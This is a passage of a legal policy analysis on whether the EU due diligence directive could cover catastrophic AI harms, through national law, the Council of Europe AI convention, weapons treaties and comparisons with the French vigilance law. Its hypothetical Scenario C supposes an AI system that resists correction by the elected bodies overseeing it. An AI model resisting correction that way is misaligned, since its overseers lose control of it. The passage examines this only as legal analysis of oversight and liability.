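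| A developer must test that it can stop an agent before giving the agent internet access | Yes, because it concerns a specific situation |
| A developer must report a loss of control within 72 hours | Yes, because it is not a general due diligence obligation |

The second rule is the closest to a due diligence law for AI catastrophe. A developer could object that only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a law covering all of them in effect regulates an entire sector. A legislature could best answer this by defining the law's scope by the model and the harm. The national law would then not apply to the company's other activities, such as selling cloud storage or employing cleaners, which the directive's ordinary process would continue to cover.

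Such a law could go further than the annex. It would not have to depend on the abuse of a right, and it could cover what customers do with a model, which would address the main difficulty in Scenario A. It could also apply to developers too small for the directive to cover.

The AI Act may be a greater obstacle than Article 4. According to the Act's first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to do so. The second rule in the table would overlap with the Act's requirements for models with systemic risk, so a developer would have a serious argument against that rule even if the directive allowed it. A rule about how a company supervises agents inside its own systems might overlap less, but it could also count as a restriction on use.

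#### Widening the annex in national law

A member state might instead add an AI entry to the annex when it turns the directive into national law. Article 4(1) does not protect Article 3 or the annex, so Article 4(2) seems to allow stricter versions of them. Recital 31 of the 2024 directive lists "the definitions" among the matters on which national law may be stricter, even where this indirectly raises the level of protection under the protected articles. Van den Berghe and colleagues recommend removing or clarifying words in entry 15, so they evidently think member states have some freedom here.

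The argument against national changes to the list relies on the purpose of Omnibus I. The stated aim in Recital 38 is to ensure that member states "do not go beyond" the directive. Article 8, a protected provision, requires companies to look for adverse impacts. If each country could define those impacts differently, companies would follow the same steps everywhere but look for different harms, and much of the benefit of common rules would be lost.

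The argument in favour is somewhat stronger, because the legislators rewrote the list of protected provisions in 2026 and could have included Article 3. They also knew that recital 31 named the definitions as an area where member states have freedom. Still, only the Court of Justice could settle the point. A government that wanted to limit the risk could add a narrow entry, for instance on deaths caused by losing control of an AI system. It could defend that entry both as a stricter definition and as a rule on a specific danger. It could defend an entry covering "all serious harm from technology" only as a stricter definition.

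A wider national annex might also apply to very few developers, because only one member state regulates each company under the directive. A small member state could therefore adopt a good AI entry that applied to no frontier developers. A large member state might hesitate to impose duties on its companies that their competitors elsewhere in the EU did not have.

Some governments may prefer to do less, and Omnibus I amended Article 1(2) to let member states cut back existing due diligence laws to align them with the directive.

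### The politics of reopening the directive

Since 2025, nearly all the political pressure has been to shrink the directive. Recital 37 of Omnibus I quotes a report on European competitiveness that called due diligence "a major source of regulatory burden". Some proposals went further than the final law. According to the Japanese stock exchange group JPX (2025), a version before the European Parliament in October 2025 would in principle have limited due diligence to direct business partners. The legislators did not adopt that limit.

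The United States has also pressed for changes. In a joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, the EU promised to make efforts to ensure that the directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) describes this as a commitment to ensure that result, which is slightly stronger than the statement's wording. American officials can cite even the weaker wording whenever the EU considers a new duty.

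They would very likely cite it against an AI entry, because many leading frontier developers are American. The EU could reply that the entry would apply to companies from every country and concern safety, not trade, but it might still have to defend the entry in tariff negotiations.

García Esteban also identifies pressure from China, where new rules restrict the supply chain information that companies need for due diligence. This matters less for AI catastrophe, because the relevant facts in Scenarios A and B are mostly in the developer's own records. An AI entry limited to a company's own operations would largely avoid the problem.

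Reopening the directive would also be risky for its supporters. Once the Commission proposes an amendment, Parliament and the Council can try to change other parts of the text, so a proposal to add AI catastrophe to the annex could lead them to delete several existing entries. Human rights and environmental organisations might therefore prefer to leave the annex alone, even if they agreed that AI catastrophe belonged in it.

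Nobody is likely to change the annex before the 2031 review, and any earlier clarification will probably come from guidelines or a court. A fatal incident like Scenario B could change this quickly. But legislators might well respond by amending the AI Act, which already deals with frontier models and does not require anyone to show that a company has abused a human right.

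## The Council of Europe AI convention as a possible entry

A legislator looking for a treaty to add to the annex would probably think first of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU but includes all 27 EU member states. The EU has ratified the convention, but none of its member states has, and the Commission can add a treaty by delegated act only if all of them have ratified it.

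### Who has ratified it

The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024, and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The European Parliament (2026) gave its consent on 11 March 2026. EU governments approved the convention on 21 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

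The convention is not yet in force. Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify it first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second signatory to ratify on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe's list for November shows no others. Three more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least two Council of Europe members. Even if all three ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027, because there is a waiting period of at least three months.

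Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. No EU member state, including France, has signed in its own name, and the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified the convention. Some websites report otherwise. For example, an update to Werner's (2024) article *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the United Kingdom, France and Norway have ratified the convention and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of its entry into force.

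### What the convention requires

#### Public authorities and private companies

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention's full text. The convention covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes this lifecycle as running from design to retirement and including testing, supply and monitoring, whoever carries out the activities.

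Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks that other private companies create, either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures.

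The EU chose the first option. It declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It will do so through the AI Act, its main law on AI, though other EU laws may contribute. The declaration therefore gives companies no new duties. It also does not mention development, so it does not cover training a model in California if the company neither supplies nor uses the model in the EU. The directive, by contrast, covers a large company's own operations wherever they take place.

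#### Exclusions

The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities related to protecting its national security. The three scenarios concern commercial developers, so these exclusions matter little unless the system in Scenario C runs something military.

The exclusion for research matters more, because the agent in Scenario B may run on an unreleased model. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is unclear whether a developer makes a system available for use when only its own staff use it. But the exception for risky testing should cover an agent that could reach a hospital's network, and the incidents of July 2026 show that tests can affect outsiders.

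#### Managing risks

Article 16 is the part that most resembles due diligence. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, considering actual and potential impacts. The measures must account for severity and probability, apply throughout the system's lifecycle, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

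A company preparing for the directive would recognise most of these steps. Unlike the directive, Article 16 covers impacts on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights, and it does not require anyone to have abused a right. However, it leaves governments a great deal of freedom. According to the explanatory report, they can rely on existing laws, and non-binding guidance can count as a measure.

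Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government might, for example, consider prohibiting ministries from using systems that they cannot override. If it considers a ban and decides against one, it has still complied. The paragraph also refers to "uses", so it does not clearly cover developing a dangerous system.

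### Does it cover the same subject matter?

The Commission may add an instrument to Section 2 only if it covers the same subject matter as those already there. There is a good argument that the convention meets this test, at least in part. Its preamble refers to both UN Covenants and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, all of which are already listed, and its Article 4 requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations.

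The ILO conventions in Section 2 deal only with work, so an instrument can evidently apply human rights to a single field and still belong there. A company could therefore make only a fairly weak objection that the listed instruments protect people while the AI convention regulates a technology.

The provisions on democracy and the rule of law are harder to fit in. The ICCPR protects voting and fair trials, but not democratic institutions for their own sake. The directive's review clause treats impacts on good governance as something legislators might add later, which suggests the annex does not cover them yet. The Commission would therefore have the most difficulty with the provisions that could help in Scenario C.

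### Can every member state ratify it?

#### The literal reading

On a literal reading, the convention is far from meeting the directive's ratification condition. It is 27 ratifications short, whereas the ILO safety conventions were seven and nine short in 2026. Member states also cannot supply the missing ratifications on their own initiative.

The reason is that, under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. In reasoning reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), the Commission argued that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, both in the organisations it covers and in what it requires of them. The Council agreed, concluding in recital 5 of its decision that "only the Union should become a party to the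 Convention". Where the EU has such exclusive competence, member states can take part only if the EU empowers them to.

Under Recital 6, the Commission should propose allowing member states to join the convention alongside the EU if the EU fails to get the 27 votes it wants, one for each member state, in the Conference of the Parties. The conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so other parties could refuse the EU those votes.

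Member states might therefore become able to ratify because the EU had lost a dispute about voting, which is unrelated to whether companies should have duties under the convention. They would still not be obliged to join, and each would have to complete its own procedure. Even on the fastest timetable, the conference might not settle its rules until spring 2028, so 27 ratifications before the directive's 2031 review are very unlikely.

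#### The argument that the EU's ratification is enough

A lawyer could challenge the literal reading by citing Article 216(2) TFEU, which makes agreements concluded by the EU binding on its institutions and member states. In 2022, the Council limited the annex to treaties that every member state had ratified because it needed to justify holding companies to commitments made by states. Once the convention is in force, it will bind all 27 member states through EU law, so the same justification seems to apply. It would also be odd to exclude a treaty because the member states had acted together through the EU. The drafters may not have thought about treaties that the EU concludes alone.

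This is a reasonable argument for changing the condition, but a weaker argument that the convention already meets it. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts obligations towards the other parties. Article 216(2) instead creates an obligation within EU law, and does not make France or Poland a party to the convention.

The two procedures also differ in whether a single government can block the outcome. According to the Commission's memorandum, the Council could approve the convention by qualified majority, so the EU could have concluded it over the objections of some member states. The directive's condition gives each member state a veto. If the EU's ratification were enough to meet that condition, a government could lose its veto without having accepted the treaty.

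A court would probably prefer the literal reading, particularly because the condition limits a power that the legislators delegated to the Commission. If the Commission listed the convention based only on the EU's ratification, a member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul the delegated act and would have a good chance of winning.

Parliament and the Council could avoid the problem through ordinary legislation, either by listing the convention themselves or by amending the condition so that treaties the EU has concluded on behalf of all member states also qualify. The second option would be more useful in the long run, since the EU may conclude other AI treaties alone.

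Article 3 of the Council's decision probably does not prevent legislation from listing the convention, though a company might argue that it does. It requires the EU to implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, and the directive is also EU law. Recital 5 of the decision gives examples of other relevant laws, including those on data protection, product safety and liability for defective products. It does not mention the directive, but the examples are not exhaustive. Article 3 seems to show which laws the Council expected the EU to use.

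### What listing it would add

Listing the convention would not by itself bring any of the three scenarios within the definition of an adverse impact. The residual clause covers rights contained in a listed instrument, and according to the convention's explanatory report, no provision of the convention "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the convention's text supports the same reading. Most of the articles in Chapters II to VI begin with "Each Party shall", and about half of them require a government to adopt or maintain measures.

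The convention is addressed to states, as are the UN Covenants, so this is not decisive. But the Covenants name rights that people hold, such as the right to life, and one can ask whether a company has abused them. It is much harder to say how a company could abuse a government's duty under the convention to maintain a framework for managing risks. The articles of the convention that come closest to creating rights concern complaints, remedies and telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, and these are of little use against an outbreak or a loss of control.

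#### Scenarios A and B

In Scenario A, listing the convention would add almost nothing to what the right to life already provides. The convention covers the use of AI systems as well as their development, but listing it would not change the directive's chain of activities, which would still exclude customers' use. Article 16 of the convention also refers to a system's "context and intended use", which fits poorly with a criminal's misuse of a general-purpose model. A supervisor could cite the explanatory report's list of activities to show that a developer's design, testing and supply are separate activities, but this would only modestly support treating them as the developer's own operations.

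The right to life probably already covers the deaths in Scenario B. The convention's requirements on testing and monitoring could help a supervisor decide which measures are appropriate, although the OECD's guidance on AI is more detailed.

Under Article 21, nothing in the convention limits human rights or related obligations under other agreements. The convention's exclusion for research therefore cannot narrow the right to life in the ICCPR, even if the company cites the exclusion in its defence to argue that unreleased systems should not count.

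#### Scenario C

The convention would be most useful in the early stage of Scenario C, where the best argument relies on political participation under Article 25 of the ICCPR. The main objection to that argument is that Article 25 does not guarantee that an elected government can carry out its decisions. Article 5(1) of the AI convention helps to answer this objection because it requires measures that seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions". A parliament that cannot correct the AI system running its electricity grid has lost some of its effectiveness.

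Listing the convention would also help meet the residual clause's requirement of direct impairment, because the clause does not require the impaired interest to come from the same instrument as the right. A lawyer could take the right from the ICCPR and argue that the AI convention protects the effectiveness of democratic institutions as a legal interest.

This argument has limits. The words "used to undermine" suggest a person who uses AI as a tool against democracy, but in Scenario C a system may resist correction without anyone wanting it to. Article 5(2) lacks this wording and requires parties to protect democratic processes more generally, but its examples are public debate and the free formation of opinions. In the passive route, where people gradually come to rely on AI, the supervisor would still have to show that a company had abused a right.

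Much of this benefit may be available without amending the annex. EU courts interpret EU legislation, as far as possible, in line with international agreements that the EU has concluded. Once the convention is in force, a lawyer arguing about political participation could cite Article 5, which would carry more authority than the non-binding Maastricht Principles. However, only listing the convention in the annex could make the effectiveness of democratic institutions an interest that the residual clause itself protects.

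#### A later protocol

A new treaty attached to the convention could do more. The preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and a protocol on loss of control could give people a right to effective human control over the systems that govern them. Under recital 8 of the Council's decision, the EU must decide for each future agreement whether it or its member states should join. If the member states could ratify the protocol themselves, the literal condition would become possible to meet, although 27 governments would still have to act. No such protocol exists, and states that wanted one would have to agree on what human control means.

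## Weapons treaties as possible entries

The Commission can't add the AI convention to the annex until every member state has ratified it, and none has. All 27 member states, however, joined the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction long ago, and those treaties deal with the kind of attack in Scenario A. The annex has entries on mercury, hazardous waste and trade in endangered species, but none on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

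### What the missing instruments require

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It binds only states, but Article IV requires each one to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its territory and elsewhere under its control. States normally do this through criminal law. The convention has no inspectors, so nobody routinely checks how well states meet this obligation.

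The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) affects companies more directly. Article I forbids a state to help "anyone", in any way, to do what the convention prohibits. Article VII requires each state to extend the prohibitions to private persons and companies, including through criminal law. An international organisation inspects chemical plants, many of which are privately owned.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) allows five states, including France, to keep nuclear weapons, while the other parties promise not to acquire any. It has no article on private persons. It affects companies indirectly, because states without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material, and other states may supply them with such material only if it is subject to the same inspection.

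UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) is mainly about private actors. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from assisting or financing anyone who does. States must also control exports of related materials, equipment and technology.

Criminal laws of this kind usually apply to people who know what they are helping with. The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism, for instance, requires member states to punish the development and supply of such weapons, but only when done intentionally and with a terrorist aim. A developer that carelessly let a customer misuse its model would not commit that offence. Due diligence law could add to these criminal laws because it requires companies to look for dangers they do not yet know about.

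### Why the annex omits them

#### What the drafting record shows

The drafting record gives general criteria for choosing instruments but no specific reason for leaving out weapons treaties. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022) explains that the human rights instruments had to be ratified by all member states and belong to the internationally recognised "minimum list". The UN Guiding Principles set such a minimum, which consists of the Universal Declaration, the two Covenants and the core ILO standards and includes no weapons treaties. But the legislators did not apply this criterion strictly, since the annex includes the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which is not on the UN's minimum list either.

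Amendments from the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee would have added eight entries to the list of instruments, covering human rights, labour, anti-corruption and humanitarian matters (European Parliament, 2023). None was a treaty on weapons of mass destruction.

The committee proposed that what is now entry 15 should cover environmental degradation that "impairs health, such as causing epidemics". The final entry omits these words, but under a recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2024), environmental due diligence should include avoiding degradation that leads to "adverse health effects such as epidemics". A lawyer could cite this recital to argue that entry 15 covers an outbreak, but only if environmental damage caused it. The recital is based on the "One Health" approach, which links the health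 of people, animals and ecosystems, so it was probably aimed at diseases that spread from animals rather than at weapons.

#### What is only inference

Weapons treaties may have been omitted because they are addressed to states, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the UN Covenants are too.

A better one is that due diligence is mainly a way to manage harm from lawful business, while biological and chemical weapons have no lawful market. A company that finds a biological weapons programme at a supplier should call the police rather than negotiate a prevention plan. *Due diligence and corporate accountability in the arms value chain* (2024), a study by the Belgian research institute IPIS, similarly focuses on conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and treats totally banned weapons as a separate category.

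But the annex covers slavery, which is also illegal everywhere. The difference may be that slavery, unlike biological weapons, occurs in the supply chains of ordinary goods such as clothes and food. The drafters had no obvious reason to expect that an ordinary commercial product might help a customer make a biological weapon.

### Arms exports and the argument from licensing

The legislators did discuss conventional arms, and their decision shows how they might respond to a proposal on weapons of mass destruction.

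The Commission's 2022 proposal treated arms companies like any others. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU arms and conflict-affected areas in the corporate sustainable due diligence directive*, the proposal covered the full value chain, but its annex did not refer to humanitarian law. The Council then removed the use of all products from the duty. It also added an exemption for export-controlled products, which remains in Article 3(1)(g)(ii) of the directive. Once a state has authorised the export of a dual-use or military product, the chain of activities excludes its distribution, transport and storage.

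The reason, according to a recital in the Council of the European Union's 2024 text, is that export-control laws also address harm to human rights. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, for example, states should consider whether a buyer might use the goods for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law.

Critics replied that a state's licence does not relieve a company of its own responsibility. ECCHR's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Must Fully Cover the Arms Sector* (2023), a joint statement by campaigning organisations, argues that arms companies often know more than the licensing authority, because they have staff in the destination country and long relationships with their customers. The organisations wanted the directive to cover the whole arms value chain and the annex to include the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties of humanitarian law. They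 also wanted an open-ended definition of human rights to replace the list.

The licensing system has weaknesses too. Verfassungsblog's *Including the Arms Sector in the EU Corporate Due Diligence Directive* (2023) points out that one member state can grant a licence that another has refused. It adds that the Arms Trade Treaty, which governs conventional arms, lets each state decide what counts as an "overriding risk", and that some of those states own arms companies.

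Heidi Hautala, a Green member of the European Parliament, proposed adding the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court to the annex, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Heidi HAUTALA related to 2022/0051(COD)*. Another of her amendments would have named the weapons trade, including dual-use items, as a high-impact sector, along with "technology, digital activities and online platforms". AI developers would very likely have belonged to the latter group.

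The final directive adopts none of this. It mentions humanitarian law in the recitals but not in the annex. In addition to the recital on export controls, one recital advises companies to adapt their codes of conduct for conflict areas in line with the Geneva Conventions. Every member state has ratified the four conventions, so the ratification condition did not prevent the legislators from listing them. A proposal to list weapons treaties could therefore meet that condition and still fail politically.

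The exclusion for exports applies only to what business partners do with a product downstream, not to the company's own operations or its suppliers. A missile manufacturer must therefore still examine its own factories. If an AI model needed an export licence, its developer would still have to examine its own training, testing and safeguards after receiving the licence.

### Do EU export controls cover AI models?

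Most AI models do not need an export licence. The dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, defines dual-use items broadly enough to include software that people can use to develop weapons of mass destruction, so a capable general-purpose model could be a dual-use item. But a dual-use item needs a licence only if it is on a control list or a special rule applies.

The control list, which the Commission updated in 2025, covers some advanced chips and quantum computers but has no entry for general-purpose AI models or their weights. It does include certain software specially designed for making or using listed equipment, so a narrow model built for that purpose might need a licence.

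Under Article 4 of the regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, and member states may extend the licence requirement to exporters with grounds for suspicion. These rules do not require a developer to investigate customers it knows nothing about.

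The regulation also has two gaps that matter for Scenario A. It mainly controls exports from the EU, so a customer in Paris can generally use a French company's model without a licence. Its control list generally exempts software in the public domain, which could let a developer publish a model's weights even if the Commission added such models to the list.

The directive's export exclusion therefore does not apply to most AI models, because they are not subject to export controls. The reason for the exclusion does not apply to them either, because no licensing authority examines them. If the EU added frontier models to its export control list, authorities could check some foreign customers, but distributors' handling of a licensed model would fall outside the chain of activities. Under the Council of the European Union's recital, exporters are also expected to consider their due diligence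 findings when they comply with export law, so a developer that had found its safeguards weak would have to take that into account when it applied for a licence.

### Could the Commission add the treaties?

#### Ratification

All 27 member states are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some joined by accession, a procedure for states that did not sign a treaty while it was open for signature. France joined the biological and nuclear treaties this way. It also acceded to the ICCPR, which the drafters treated as ratified by all member states, so they must have counted accession as ratification.

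Resolution 1540 does not meet the directive's condition, because states do not ratify Security Council resolutions. The resolution binds every UN member under the UN Charter, and a lawyer could argue that member states accepted such resolutions in advance when they joined the UN. But this argument has the same weakness as relying on the EU's ratification of the AI convention, because the condition depends on who has ratified an instrument, and being bound by it is not enough. The resolution's exclusion is unfortunate, since it is the closest of the four to Scenario A, but Parliament and the Council could still refer to it in ordinary legislation.

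#### The right to life and weapons of mass destruction

Adding the three treaties to Section 2 would achieve little. They contain no individual human rights for the residual clause to cover, and they hardly deal with the same subject matter as the Covenants.

The more promising route is to add particular treaty articles to entry 1, which the Commission may do only if those articles fall within the scope of the right to life. The best evidence that they do is paragraph 66 of General comment No. 36, where the UN Human Rights Committee considers the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life. The Committee describes these weapons as indiscriminate and able to destroy human life "on a catastrophic scale", and says states must take all necessary measures to stop their proliferation, including measures to prevent non-state actors from acquiring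 them.

In a footnote to this paragraph, the UN Human Rights Committee cites all three treaties, along with two others on nuclear weapons. It does not cite Resolution 1540, although the duty concerning non-state actors closely resembles the one in the resolution.

A company could reply that the UN Human Rights Committee was referring to separate obligations, not treating weapons treaties as part of human rights law. Paragraph 66 requires states to act "in accordance with their international obligations", which suggests that the detailed duties come from other sources. According to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, several nuclear-armed states argued during the drafting that weapons of mass destruction were outside the ICCPR altogether. In a drafting debate, the Committee's chair reminded members that the comment was about the right to life, not about such weapons.

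The chair's remark only weakly supports the company, because the chair was warning against trying to cover every related topic. The Committee adopted the paragraph despite the states' objections, and in 1984 it had already described nuclear weapons as one of the greatest threats to the right to life. A treaty article can also protect life without mentioning it, and "within the scope" does not seem to require that the whole treaty be about human rights.

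The argument is strongest for Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because both require states to stop private people from acquiring weapons. It is weaker for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mostly governs relations between states and allows five of them to keep their nuclear weapons. France, the only EU member state with nuclear weapons, would have a reason to object.

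| Instrument | Have all member states ratified or acceded? | Does it address help for a private weapon-maker? | Could the Commission add an article to entry 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Not expressly | Arguably |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | No, its ban on assistance concerns states | Doubtful |
| Resolution 1540 | No, states cannot ratify it | Yes | No |

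Adding the treaty articles would only guide the interpretation of entry 1, not create a new prohibition. Supervisors must already interpret that entry in line with Article 6(1) of the ICCPR, so a lawyer can already cite paragraph 66, which is part of a non-binding comment. If the treaty articles were listed, the lawyer could rely on binding law instead.

### Scenario A: a company that did not intend to help

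Suppose the Commission has added the relevant articles of the biological and chemical weapons treaties to entry 1, and a customer then uses a developer's model to help make a biological weapon. Nobody at the developer wanted this or knew about it.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not clearly make the company responsible. The company has not produced or acquired a weapon, and the convention's express ban on assistance covers help given to states and international organisations. Article IV requires governments to prevent private weapons programmes.

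The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on helping anyone "in any way" is wider, but it would not apply to an outbreak of an infectious disease. It is also unclear whether a company can "assist" somebody without knowing what they are doing. A shop that unknowingly sells a knife to a murderer has not assisted the murder in the usual sense. The treaty would be more useful if the company's monitoring had flagged the customer and staff had left the account open, but the existing entry on the right to life is also strongest in that case.

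The Committee's reasoning makes it easier to cover a careless company. Paragraph 66 requires states to take measures to prevent the acquisition of weapons, so a state can fail in its duty without wanting anyone to have one. Applied to a company, this reasoning supports the broad reading of "abuse", under which poor safeguards can be enough. It is still an analogy, because a company can't police the whole population as a state can.

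The directive's own approach to causation may help more than any weapons treaty. Under a recital in the Council of the European Union's 2024 text, a company can cause an impact jointly with a business partner through acts or omissions. This includes cases where the company "substantially facilitates" the partner's conduct, but not minor or trivial contributions, and the recital does not require intent. A customer with a commercial contract may be a business partner, so a developer whose model substantially helped such a customer could, on this view, have jointly caused the deaths. The contribution might be too minor if the customer could easily have found the same help elsewhere.

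The company would object that the recital can't bring a customer's use into the chain of activities. The supervisor would have to base its case on the company's own decisions about safeguards and release, as with the right to life. The recital helps that case because it applies even when entities outside the chain also cause the harm.

Parliament and the Council could go further and add a prohibition on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to Section 1. This entry could cover people who survive an attack with permanent injuries, whom the right to life protects less clearly. But the prohibition alone would not settle whether a company commits an abuse if it carelessly helps weapon-makers. It would also fit awkwardly under Section 1's heading, which refers to prohibitions in human rights instruments. A reference to the treaties is therefore less useful for Scenario A than an express rule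 on what a company must do to prevent its products from helping weapon-makers.

### Scenarios B and C

None of these instruments covers Scenario B, because an agent that disables hospital computers does not use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The proposals on humanitarian law would not have helped much either, because the Geneva Conventions protect hospitals in armed conflict and the attack in Scenario B has no connection to a war.

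The treaties are also irrelevant to the early stage of Scenario C. They could matter later if AI systems gained access to weapons of mass destruction, and the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect against accidental use. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to transfer control over their weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The drafters were thinking of other states and organisations, though a lawyer might argue that the ban also prevents a government from giving an AI system control over its arsenal. In any case, that duty would bind the government. The developer that supplied the system would be responsible under the directive only if its own conduct was an abuse of the right to life.

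## How other due diligence laws and standards define protected interests

Adding a treaty to the annex would keep the directive's method of defining harm by naming rights and instruments. Other due diligence laws and standards use broader language, and some would cover the three scenarios more easily.

| Law or standard | What it protects | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The directive | 16 listed rights, other rights in listed treaties on certain conditions, and listed environmental obligations | Fines, with a ceiling of 3% of turnover |
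| French duty of vigilance law (2017) | Human rights and fundamental freedoms, the health and safety of persons, and the environment | Court orders and damages |
| German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (2021) | 11 listed prohibitions, a catch-all, and duties from three environmental treaties | Fines of up to 2% of turnover |
| Norwegian Transparency Act (2021) | "Fundamental human rights" and decent working conditions | Orders and financial penalties |
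| UN Guiding Principles (2011) | "Internationally recognized human rights" | None |
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises (revised 2023) | People, the environment and society, across several subjects | A non-binding complaints procedure |

### France: three general phrases

The French law requires a company to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" if it and its subsidiaries have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, which hears all cases under the law, reproduces the law's current text in full in its *Jugement rendu le 25 Juin 2026* (2026). The plan must identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, people's health and safety, and the environment. It covers harm resulting from the activities of the company, companies it controls, and subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established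 commercial relationship.

The most useful words for AI catastrophe are "health and safety of persons". Someone who dies in an outbreak has plainly suffered harm to health, and nobody has to work out which treaty right a company has abused. The French word for harm, *atteinte*, can also mean an infringement. A company might therefore argue that harm to human rights requires a legal wrong, but it could hardly argue the same about harm to health.

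No public authority supervises the plans. Anyone with a sufficient interest can send the company a formal notice and, after three months, ask the court to order the company to comply, with a penalty for delay if necessary.

#### The fine that the Constitutional Council struck down

The French parliament also wanted a civil fine, which Le Club des juristes (2017), a legal think tank, puts at EUR 10 million to 30 million. The Constitutional Council struck it down on 23 March 2017, before the law took effect, because parliament had defined the infringement too imprecisely to punish it with a fine. The Council objected to the "extensive and indeterminate nature" (French Foreign Ministry translation) of the references to human rights and fundamental freedoms, and to the range of companies and activities covered.

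The Council upheld the duty itself. Simmons & Simmons' *Publication of the law regarding duty of care* (2017) notes that the Council found none of the remaining terms unconstitutional, and LDH (2017), a human rights organisation that had campaigned for the law, stressed that the Council had confirmed the law was intelligible. In France, then, a law can impose a duty in general words if a court spells out the duty before any sanction follows, but it cannot attach an immediate fine to such words. The Council did not single out "health and safety" as too vague, so a fine limited to that interest might have had a better chance of being upheld.

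#### La Poste

French courts took years to clarify what the duty of vigilance law required. *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (Morgan Lewis, March 2024) identified only one claim that a court had found admissible, a postal union's case against the French postal group La Poste. Claims against other companies had failed because of defects in the formal notice.

La Poste's plan divided its risks into the three categories in the law, described them in general terms and called most of them "minor" or "controlled". The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025) upheld an order to complete the plan. The judges held that a company need not publish every risk, but that its risk map must identify, analyse and rank the most serious ones. La Poste's map did not indicate how serious each risk was, and the company had deducted the effect of its own safeguards before presenting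 the result. The map also mentioned child labour and forced labour but not illegal employment, which the evidence showed was a real problem.

A company must therefore be specific even when the law is broad. A developer that wrote in its plan only that "misuse of our products" was under control would probably lose on the same grounds. It would have to name the most serious forms of misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, and show how serious they would be without its safeguards.

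The case gives less guidance on what a company must do once it has identified a risk, because the lower court had refused to order particular measures against illegal employment or harassment and the union did not appeal against that refusal.

#### TotalEnergies

The courts have so far read the law most broadly in a case against the oil company TotalEnergies. Four associations and the City of Paris argued that the company's plan had to cover climate change, including the emissions from customers who burn its oil and gas. In 2024 those emissions were 342 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about ten times the 34 million from the group's own operations. TotalEnergies replied that climate change was a global problem with many causes, and that the law did not cover its customers' activities.

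The court rejected both arguments on 25 June 2026. The law does not list the rights it protects, so the judges consulted the parliamentary record, which referred to all the fundamental rights in France's constitutional texts and international commitments. They gave "environment" its widest meaning, which includes the climate.

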